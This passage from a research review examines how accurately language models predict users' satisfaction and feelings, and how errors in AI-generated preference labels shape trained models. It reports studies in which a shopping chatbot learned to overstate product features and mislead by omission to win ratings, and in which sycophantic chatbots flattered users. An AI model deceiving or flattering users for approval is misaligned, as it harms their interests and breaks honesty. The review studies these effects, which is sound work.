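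Models playing customers also tolerate more mistakes than people do. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised when it learned that its booking was for a different trip, and asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway. Customers like this are easier to serve, and the agent passed the automatic check for success in up to 77.8 per cent of its conversations with a simulator, compared with 63.6 per cent of those with people.

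Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulators show too little frustration, but the evidence for this is weaker. They counted words such as "annoyed" and "ugh", a method that misses the irritation in a curt "Wrong reservation". In a comparison on 50 tasks, such words appeared in 1.3 per cent of people's messages and the same share of GPT-5 mini's. With a new prompt to push back and show frustration after errors, among other things, GPT-5 mini became less polite, but the share of its messages containing these words fell to 0.7 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes showed too much emotion. Playing a customer who couldn't find the right email address, it wrote "Ugh, can't anything go right?", while the person in the same task calmly apologised for not having the order number.

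The participants also had no real flight at stake. Someone about to miss a wedding would probably be angrier than someone paid to imagine it, so the gap could be larger in real situations than in this study.

### Customers who lose interest

People assigned to play a customer also can't decide that they no longer want the flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real customers, who were parents talking to an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

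Chen gave a version of Claude the real conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another prompt had a model place both the real and the simulated message on a scale of closeness to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). The error is then:

*bias = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message*

The bias averaged 0.09 for parents who went on to pay and 0.40 for those who didn't. Those who didn't pay resisted in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. They were considering the purchase in 21.9 per cent of real messages and 40.1 per cent of simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote only "Busy", Claude asked how much the service cost. Despite the small average bias for buyers, Claude had them considering the purchase in 46.6 per cent of messages, when the real figure was 33.7. The difference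 was largest after a sales pitch, when real parents were considering the purchase in 45 per cent of cases and simulated parents in 75 per cent.

A simulator based on DeepSeek made much the same errors. When Chen told Claude that it could be impatient or uninterested, its average bias fell from 0.24 to −0.04. But the simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (0.10), and the simulated buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19). Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

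That conclusion is too harsh, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this gap. Suppose two conversations are identical until one parent writes "Busy" and leaves, while the other asks the price and pays. A simulator that gave each reply half the time would be right on average, but it would seem too keen compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who paid, because the conversation so far doesn't show which parent is being simulated. The overall bias of 0.24 is therefore better evidence than this gap that simulators are too cooperative, and a single instruction removed that bias.

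The scale also measures a model's estimate of how willing a customer is to buy. Nobody asked the parents how they felt, and a parent who writes "Busy" may be irritated or just busy.

### Users who argue

In a different setting, most simulators push back more often than people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In each one, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Five models from late 2026 or shortly before wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back. The table shows the percentage of users who pushed back, among those who replied.

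| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

The figures for the Claude models come from only 200 of the conversations, in which real users pushed back at about the usual rates. All the simulators except Haiku pushed back more than people did. Luna, the main simulator in the study, also pushed back just as often when the assistant had agreed with it.

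Luna's reactions seem to have depended on whether the assistant was right. Luna disputed the assistant's position 58 per cent of the time when a judge model considered it wrong and 16 per cent when the judge considered it right. Real users did so 12 and 7 per cent of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

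This doesn't necessarily contradict the customer-service results. More pushback doesn't have to mean more frustration, since a simulated user who corrects a point of physics may be perfectly calm. Real users can show displeasure by closing the window, which simulators seldom do, and the comparison leaves out users who left. It also relies on a model from the same family as Luna to recognise pushback, since Huang collected no human labels for this. But the results do show that simulated users aren't uniformly too cooperative, so a developer can't apply the same correction every time.

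### Predicting the score

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to fill in a survey after each customer-service conversation, and had models rate the same conversations. They examined GPT-5.1 most closely. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human, which is more than half the range, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about willingness to use the agent again. It overrated the agent's overall performance by 18 per cent of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But it rated success at the task 0.15 points lower than people did.

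Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally showed similar patterns. Their average errors, ignoring direction, ranged from 22 to 38 per cent of the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest and weakest models in the study, had the smallest average error.

Language models that judged coding sessions erred in the opposite direction. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings from programmers who were using an AI agent for their own work. The ratings averaged 4.07 out of 5 over 1,747 sessions. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4) read the full record of a session and predicted its rating. All three generally predicted lower ratings than the programmers gave, and o3 rarely predicted a 5.

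The judges' predictions were off by 1.70 to 2.05 stars on average. Always predicting the average rating of 4.07 would have been more accurate, because ratings between 1 and 5 with that average can differ from it by at most 1.43 stars on average. The judges' predictions did tend to be somewhat higher for sessions that users rated higher, with correlations of .14 to .23, but simple statistical models trained on features of the sessions did slightly better, at .24 to .29.

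The pessimism might arise because the judges read the full record, including every failed test and wrong turn, whereas a programmer who gets working code may not care how the agent reached it. It could also reflect which users chose to give a rating. Users rated only about 5 per cent of sessions, and those who did wrote more messages than the others, although the sessions were otherwise similar.

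Some of the difficulty is that people use rating scales differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses satisfaction scores that 90 Chinese users gave to 6,474 replies while planning trips, meals, presents and courses of study. Model judges given no information about the user produced scores that correlated .13 to .21 with the user's own. A judge given a summary of how that user had rated earlier conversations reached .36. These judges all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With GPT-5.4 mini instead, the correlation was .42 for a group of 20 users.

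However, reusing the rating that the same user had given to a similar earlier reply scored .33 without judging the new reply. Most of the improvement may therefore come from knowing which users rate generously and which rate strictly. Similarly, people in the Australian diary study knew their usual mood much better than they knew which days would be bad. The full judge was clearly better than reusing earlier ratings at finding the replies that had disappointed someone, which is probably what a developer most wants to know.

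Even a lot of information about a user may not be enough to predict what will satisfy them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports for a particular reader. It infers the reader's interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor the report, and then writes it. Twenty-one computer scientists tried it on their own questions and liked 73 per cent of what it produced.

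Balepur and colleagues asked four models to predict whether a user had liked a piece of output. The models had the same material as the user, along with six examples. For every disliked piece, the test included two that the same user had liked, so always answering "liked" would be correct two-thirds of the time. None of the four models reliably did better.

The test was hard because one of the two liked pieces was always the closest in style to the disliked one, and the statistical threshold was strict enough that it could have missed a small advantage. The complaints also help explain the failure. Users objected that a claim about their work held for only some of their papers, or that a suggestion would narrow the report too much. Such objections depend partly on what the user hoped to find in the report, which only she knows.

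Judge models seem more accurate when researchers compare them with outside readers rather than with users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of conversations and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying. Two judge models agreed with these readers 59 per cent of the time, more often than the readers agreed with one another (47 per cent). But the study had no ratings from the users, so the judges may have predicted what readers expect a user to feel, as GPT-4 did with the writers and readers of emotional stories.

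### Too mild, or only too positive

Only one study in this report asked models about a user's anger, and it used a single exchange. During a frustrating coding session, William Bensen told a model that he would return to a planned framework later but had to get out of a loop of problems that day. The model agreed warmly, then ruled out ever going back. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), Bensen showed the exchange to ten kinds of model in 40 sessions, helped them find the mistake, and asked how the person would have felt.

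According to Bensen, the correct prediction was that the person would be furious. The models predicted this in 13 sessions. In most of the others, they predicted that the person would feel understood at first and then mildly uneasy. GPT-5.2 was right in all four of its sessions. Claude Sonnet found the mistake without much help in four of its five sessions but never predicted fury, so recognising what went wrong was apparently not enough to predict how much it mattered to the person. However, the study includes only one angry person, who also decided what counted as a correct answer. Other people reading the exchange might have expected mild annoyance too.

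Underestimating anger is the opposite of impact bias. GPT-5.1's high ratings aren't clear evidence of either error, because a rating that is too high can come from overestimating or underestimating the strength of a reaction.

The published gaps for GPT-5.1 combine good and bad conversations, so they show that its predictions were too positive, but not that it predicted milder reactions than people had. For example, a judge whose predictions are always 0.7 points too high would predict 2.7 for an unhappy customer who gives the agent a 2, understating her reaction. It would predict 4.7 for a happy customer who gives a 4, exaggerating her reaction. The coding judges were too negative about sessions that had mostly gone well, so they probably did predict milder reactions than people had.

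Even if models understate users' reactions, they could still have learned impact bias from people. These users gave their ratings straight after the event, when Levine and colleagues found that people exaggerate least, and impact bias is mainly an error about the following weeks. Underestimating someone's anger while it lasts is closer to the cold-to-hot empathy gap. A calm reader of Bensen's exchange might make the same mistake, and so might a model trained on what calm people write. But models exaggerated people's anger at unfair offers in the fairness game, which was also about feelings in the moment. The prompt in that game asked directly for a feeling about an unfair split, whereas in a service conversation a model has to infer the feeling from a message as short as "Wrong reservation".

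None of these studies shows whether people would make the same errors. In one, people predicted users' satisfaction, but the users gave no ratings. The others had no human predictions. Those predictions are all that Zhou and colleagues would need to add. They could show the conversations to a new group of people, ask them to predict the customers' ratings, and analyze the conversations that went well separately from those that went badly. Asking the customers again a week later would also show whether models overestimate how long a bad conversation bothers people.

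### People affected by harmful content

A satisfied user may still be worse off. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated their satisfaction with conversations between users and AI agents. Of the conversations they rated 5 or more out of 7, 57.5 per cent had failed the task, almost the same as the rate for all conversations (57.3 per cent), so high satisfaction did not indicate success. In a set of maths tutoring conversations, 38.7 per cent of those that people rated 8 or more out of 10 were demonstrably incorrect. A language model that predicted such ratings perfectly would also give high ratings to wrong explanations that pupils enjoyed.

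Offensive content may affect people other than the user. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a group of human raters judged how harmful stereotypes were. The models' average ratings correlated .64 with the human ratings, and individual models' ratings correlated between .46 and .59. But these were general raters, not people from the groups that the stereotypes describe. A model that agreed with them perfectly could still misjudge how the stereotypes affect those groups, just as healthy people misjudged the happiness of the chronically ill.

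Two studies of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, collected ratings from disabled people themselves. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and AI models rated how toxic and how ableist the same comments were. This makes it possible to check whether a model's ratings are closer to those of disabled or non-disabled people. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) extended the comparison to India, with ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India. Eight models each rated 300 comments five times, and some prompts told the model to answer as a disabled person in India.

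Both studies asked people to assess comments, not to report how the comments made them feel. The earlier one defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A woman who uses a wheelchair might rate an insult as extremely ableist but feel very little because she has read so many like it, or rate a clumsy compliment as mild and still be upset about it that evening. So a model that matched her ratings might still fail to predict her distress, and a mismatch wouldn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates it. No study appears to have compared models' predictions of distress with what the targets of such comments say they felt. Such a study would need to ask them how they feel just after reading each comment and again at the end of the day.

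## What a prediction error does to an AI-generated preference label

Developers rarely wait until the end of the day to ask people how a response made them feel, because training on a judge model's preference labels is much quicker. If the judge mispredicts how a person will feel, the mistake can change the label, and the label changes how the model trained on it replies to everyone.

### From a judgement to a changed model

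The method dates from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without paying people to compare harmful replies. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and a written principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the less harmful one. They took the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the result was 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, those numbers became the preference label. This is a soft label because it records how strongly the model favored A, while a hard label would record only that A won.

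The researchers trained a second model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful replies were. This preference model, or reward model, gives any reply a single score. The assistant then wrote new replies, the preference model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The score doesn't record why one reply beat another. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, it began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to hostile prompts, presumably because such phrases scored well.

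Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels with human ones. The AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2, which read each pair of replies in both orders because models tend to favour one position. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from an earlier version 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the model trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

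They also tried leaving out the preference model. In this version, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the rating, after rescaling, is the reward:

*score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)*

*P(1)* is the probability that the judge assigns to a rating of 1, and so on. Here the size of a rating matters as well as which reply wins. But Lee and colleagues checked their labels against human ones only by counting how often both chose the same reply. That measure treats labels of 0.6 and 0.99 as equally correct, so it cannot detect labels that are too extreme.

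According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now also use such judges to evaluate models and, when a task has no checkable answer, to reward replies that meet a written list of criteria.

Some recent rewards are based on a model's predictions of feelings, not on reports from real users. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. A conversation that upsets the simulated user and then soothes her gets the same reward as one that was pleasant throughout, if both end at 80. The method in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gives a reply +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the simulated user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative, and compares the reply with other possible replies. Mild relief and delight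 both score +1, so exaggerating the emotion changes the score only when it turns a neutral reaction into a positive or negative one.

Ordinary labels can contain a forecast too. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of work by imagining how it will probably turn out. Someone comparing two pieces of advice also has to predict how each will turn out, because the value of advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it.

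### When an exaggerated feeling changes the label

Suppose the baker asks a chatbot to check her plan for the new shop. A frank answer tells her the rent is too high, and a reassuring one tells her the plan looks sound. Her feelings over the next month can be measured in points above a neutral 0, with no upper limit. She negotiates a lower rent and averages 6 after the frank answer, but averages 5 after the reassuring one.

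Preference training usually assumes that a judge chooses between two answers as follows:

*P(A preferred) = σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))*

*u_A* and *u_B* are the values the judge gives to the answers, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. β describes how decisive the judge is. When β is 0, the judge picks at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the answer it values more. The table sets β to 1 and assumes the judge values each answer only by how the baker will feel.

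| What the judge predicts | Frank answer | Reassuring answer | P(frank preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her feelings, correctly | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Both feelings doubled | 12 | 10 | 0.88 |
| The sting of frankness overpredicted by 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |

Doubling both feelings leaves the frank answer ahead and makes the label more extreme. Hard labels would remove this error, and so would limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. *Constitutional AI* used this limit because its judge, when it reasoned in writing before answering, nearly always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. The limit would turn both 0.73 and 0.88 into 0.6, but it would turn the 0.27 into 0.4, which still favours the wrong answer.

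An error that affects both answers equally doesn't change the label. If the judge overestimates the baker's happiness by one point for either answer, it compares 7 with 6, and the label is still 0.73. Doubling every predicted feeling has the same effect as doubling β, so nobody could tell from the labels alone whether a judge exaggerates feelings or is just more decisive.

The labels then determine how often the new model is frank. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from how it behaved before training. With that penalty, the best possible result for two replies to the same prompt is:

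*odds of A against B after training = odds before training × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ k)*

*r_A* and *r_B* are the preference model's scores, and *k* is the strength of the penalty. A preference model that fits the labels perfectly learns a score gap of 1, 2 or −1 in the three cases. If both answers were equally likely before training and *k* is 1, the odds of a frank answer become 2.7 to 1 with correct labels and 7.4 to 1 with doubled feelings. With the exaggerated sting, the model gives the reassuring answer 2.7 times as often as the frank one. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't help, because its errors are always in the same direction.

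Even doubling the predicted difference in feelings can change the winner when feelings are only part of the score. Suppose another frank answer scores 1.5 points higher than the reassuring one for accuracy but 1 point lower for how it makes the baker feel. It should win by 0.5, which gives a label of 0.62. If the judge doubles the difference in feelings, the frank answer loses by 0.5 and the label is 0.38. A judge that predicts effects about twice their real size, as GPT-4 did in the simulated survey experiments, could therefore favour a comforting answer over a more accurate one even if it always correctly predicted which answer would feel better.

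Exaggeration also matters when a judge compares a feeling with a fixed limit. Suppose a model predicts how much distress a reply will cause, from 0 to 10, and the developer treats 5 or more as a violation. A reply that really causes a 4 is acceptable, but a judge that doubles distress predicts 8 and rejects it, which effectively lowers the limit from 5 to 2.5. A judge that halves distress passes a reply that causes a 7, because it predicts 3.5. Either judge could still rank every pair of replies correctly, so testing it only on comparisons would not reveal the problem.

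### Showing the judge what happened next

A judge can also be wrong about the consequences of a reply. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot learns to exploit such errors. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, to advise customers of an online shop. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three items or nothing. Only the chatbot had the items' specifications. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and also acted as judge, choosing which of two shops had given more satisfactory service.

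Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true utility with a simple rule:

*utility = 0 for buying nothing; −1 for an item without the feature; otherwise, cheapest suitable price ÷ price paid*

When the judge labelled conversations as soon as they ended, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. The Llama 2 chatbot finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a utility of −0.71. It had learned to please customers by describing products as better than they were. In one conversation, a customer bought a $1,010 television after a chatbot trained this way recommended it as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its specifications didn't give the resolution.

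Liang and colleagues then delayed the judge's choice between the shops. A model first simulated the outcome of the customer's decision, and the judge was told whether the item had the required feature before choosing. They call this hindsight simulation. A chatbot trained on these labels had a lower average rating, 0.41, but its utility was +0.18. The results for restaurant recommendations and online course advice followed the same pattern.

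The simulated outcome doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, utility still reached +0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot's claims can change what a customer expects from a television but can't change a simulation that doesn't include the conversation, so false claims no longer improve the label.

Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 participants across ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their purchase had the feature, and buyers could then return it.

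| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most troubling for anyone who trains models on immediate ratings. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, although one had often misled them. Developers who saw only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

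Hindsight did not remove every incentive to mislead. The chatbot told a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The judge received confirmation that the purchase met the requirement but no information about the items the customer hadn't bought, so the chatbot received no penalty for misleading the customer.

The evidence that the simulated judge resembles people is also limited to how well it matches majorities. In a separate check, 30 people evaluated each of ten scenarios, and the judge agreed with the majority in all ten. It could still be wrong about many individuals. If 70 per cent of people preferred the same shop each time, a judge that always chose that shop would match individuals only 70 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model predicted which description each buyer preferred.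 It was right 61.6 per cent of the time, and one of its faults was favouring longer descriptions.

Hindsight also corrects only the judge's beliefs about the outcome. A judge that learns the television lacks 8K resolution still doesn't know how much the customer will mind next month. Similarly, a simulation could show that the student who wants to transfer to Los Angeles did move, that the weather was good and that her friends stayed in Ohio. A judge with the Midwesterners' view of California would still expect her to be happier there, because it would be wrong about how sunshine affects life satisfaction. If the simulation also described her mood, that description would come from a language model, which might make the same error.

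### Approval now and regret later

The shoppers changed their minds within minutes, when they learned a fact. The results of bad advice about a quarrel or a career can take much longer to appear, and the user may never connect them to the conversation.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what they had done, rated its responses about 9 per cent higher in quality than others rated those of a less agreeable chatbot, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A preference label based on these ratings would favour the sycophantic reply. But participants stated their intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they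 later regretted the advice.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after a session and found it more helpful, so by the usual standards of preference training it was the best of the three. Yet they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. When 500 other participants tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

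Immediate approval can also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. The four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

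A developer who trained on first-session ratings would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth by a factor of nearly three. This resembles the duration part of impact bias, although nobody in the trial made a forecast. People accurately reported how they felt that day, and the developer's mistake would be to treat the first day's rating as a prediction for the twentieth.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings that Claude users gave outside experiments. They used classifiers to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

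Users gave lower ratings when they could see the harm. Some people had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives, then returned to complain that the words weren't really theirs. These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more than average, apparently because most of those users never realised it was false. Asking people again later would therefore catch only the mistakes they recognise. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

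Human feedback remains central to training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful dependence, then had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as good as picking a reply at random. Users apparently liked replies that encouraged such dependence, but the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

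Admitting ignorance has another disadvantage when users rate a reply immediately, because the model would get a worse rating than if it made something up. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied when the AI refused to answer.

Approval and later well-being don't always conflict. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which students given a well-being app called Flourish did better over time on positive mood, loneliness and belonging than students who weren't given it. The effects on loneliness and belonging were very small, but the result suggests that the other trials' disappointing findings depend partly on what developers built the chatbots to do.

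### Which reaction the label should predict

No language model made predictions in these trials, but a judge that predicted every rating perfectly would still have chosen the sycophantic chatbot. A developer therefore has to decide which reaction a judge should predict before asking whether its predictions are accurate.

In the baker example, with invented numbers, she rates the frank answer 3 and the reassuring one 5 straight after the conversation. Her experience over the following month scores 6 after the frank answer and 5 after the reassuring one. Looking back with all the facts, she rates them 7 and 4. With β = 1, the probability of preferring the frank answer is 0.12 for her immediate approval, 0.73 for her later experience and 0.95 for her considered judgement. A judge that predicted all six ratings perfectly could still produce any of these three labels, depending on which pair of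 ratings it used.

Immediate approval is easy to collect and lets users decide what is good for them. It works well for translations or code that they can check on the spot. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept this but argue that immediate approval fails for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained on later outcomes, such as reduced regret or progress towards a goal. Users could also choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them.

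It is hard to tell what caused a later outcome. A month after the conversation, the baker's mood also depends on her staff, her health and the roadworks outside. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and note that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Having a model predict how she will feel in a month makes training quick again, but every label then depends again on a forecast of feelings, including any impact bias the model has.

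Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, draw a warning from recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. Companies first trained these systems on clicks. When they realised that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued, many switched to longer-term measures, mostly whether people kept using the service. But people may keep returning because they are addicted. A chatbot company that measured later experience by counting return visits would repeat the mistake. The warm chatbots in Kirk's trial, which people were sadder to part from, would also do well on that measure.

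Later feelings can also be the wrong target even when a developer measures them properly. People adapt to many losses, so a label based only on mood a year later would rate advice that led to a lasting injury as nearly harmless if the person had got used to it. Anderson and colleagues make a related point about childbirth and hard training, which people can value despite the pain. These cases favour using the user's considered judgement as the target, meaning what she would prefer if she knew the consequences and had time to think about them.

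But a considered judgement relies on memory, and the colonoscopy patients remembered a longer, more uncomfortable procedure as the better one. Claude users who still held their false beliefs would presumably also have endorsed the conversation on reflection. If a model decides what a user would think after reflection, it may substitute its own values for hers. Sharma and colleagues count that as a harm even when it is meant to help, because they believe people have to discover their values for themselves. Denton and colleagues also warn against training towards one fixed idea of welfare, since standards of well-being differ between cultures.

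Immediate approval is the hardest of the three to defend for advice whose results come later, because people withdraw it once they know the result, as when the shoppers' average rating fell by more than a point. Choosing between later experience and considered judgement is harder, and the choice matters most for events to which people adapt. It also determines whether impact bias counts as an error. If the student in Ohio expects to be much happier in Los Angeles, she will probably approve of a reply that agrees. A judge that makes the same mistaken forecast will correctly predict her approval but overestimate her later happiness.

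### What the three views imply for the labels

Suppose a developer wants labels to reflect later experience but can check them only against human raters, who overestimate how much the frank answer will hurt by 2 points. The raters' label for the frank answer is then 0.27, while the label based on what the baker later feels is 0.73.

If models reproduce people's errors, the AI judge also gives 0.27. The developer sees that it agrees with the raters and concludes that it works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability of preferring a reply with a model's. If the model shares people's errors, this replacement changes little, so AI labels are no worse than human ones, only cheaper and far more numerous. A model trained on them would avoid giving bad news that people could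 cope with, and would encourage moves and purchases that please people less than they expect. Adding human labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the raters make the same mistake.

If models correct people's errors, the judge gives 0.73, and AI labels are better than human ones for this purpose. But by Lee and colleagues' measure, the judge is wrong about this pair and every similar one. A developer who selected judges for their agreement with raters would reject the most accurate one, or train it further on the raters' labels until it agreed.

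That training could damage an accurate model in other ways. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested a model that predicted the results of physical pushes and was initially close to the truth. Training it on comparisons, using the same formula as for the baker, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred, and safe pushes were then held back. Training it on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. The study didn't involve feelings, but it shows that training on preferences can make an accurate predictor inaccurate.

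If models make errors of their own, the effect depends on the kind of error. Simulated users who are too positive about everything would do little harm in a comparison, because the extra points cancel out. A judge that exaggerates only good news, as most of the models did with small wins, might expect the reassuring answer to please the baker 2 points more than it does. It would then score the frank answer 6 and the reassuring answer 7, and give the frank answer a label of 0.27. A judge that had copied the raters' exaggerated sting would give the same label, so the developer couldn't tell the two judges apart by their labels. The developer would have to ask each judge to predict separately how the baker will feel after each answer, and compare those predictions with what real bakers report.

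If a judge were as insensitive to amounts as GPT-4o mini was in the money study, a customer-service chatbot could earn nearly the full reward by offering 20 pence to somebody who was owed £12. Few human raters would make that mistake, so their disagreement with the judge would alert the developer. A second judge from another company might also help, but only if it didn't share the error.
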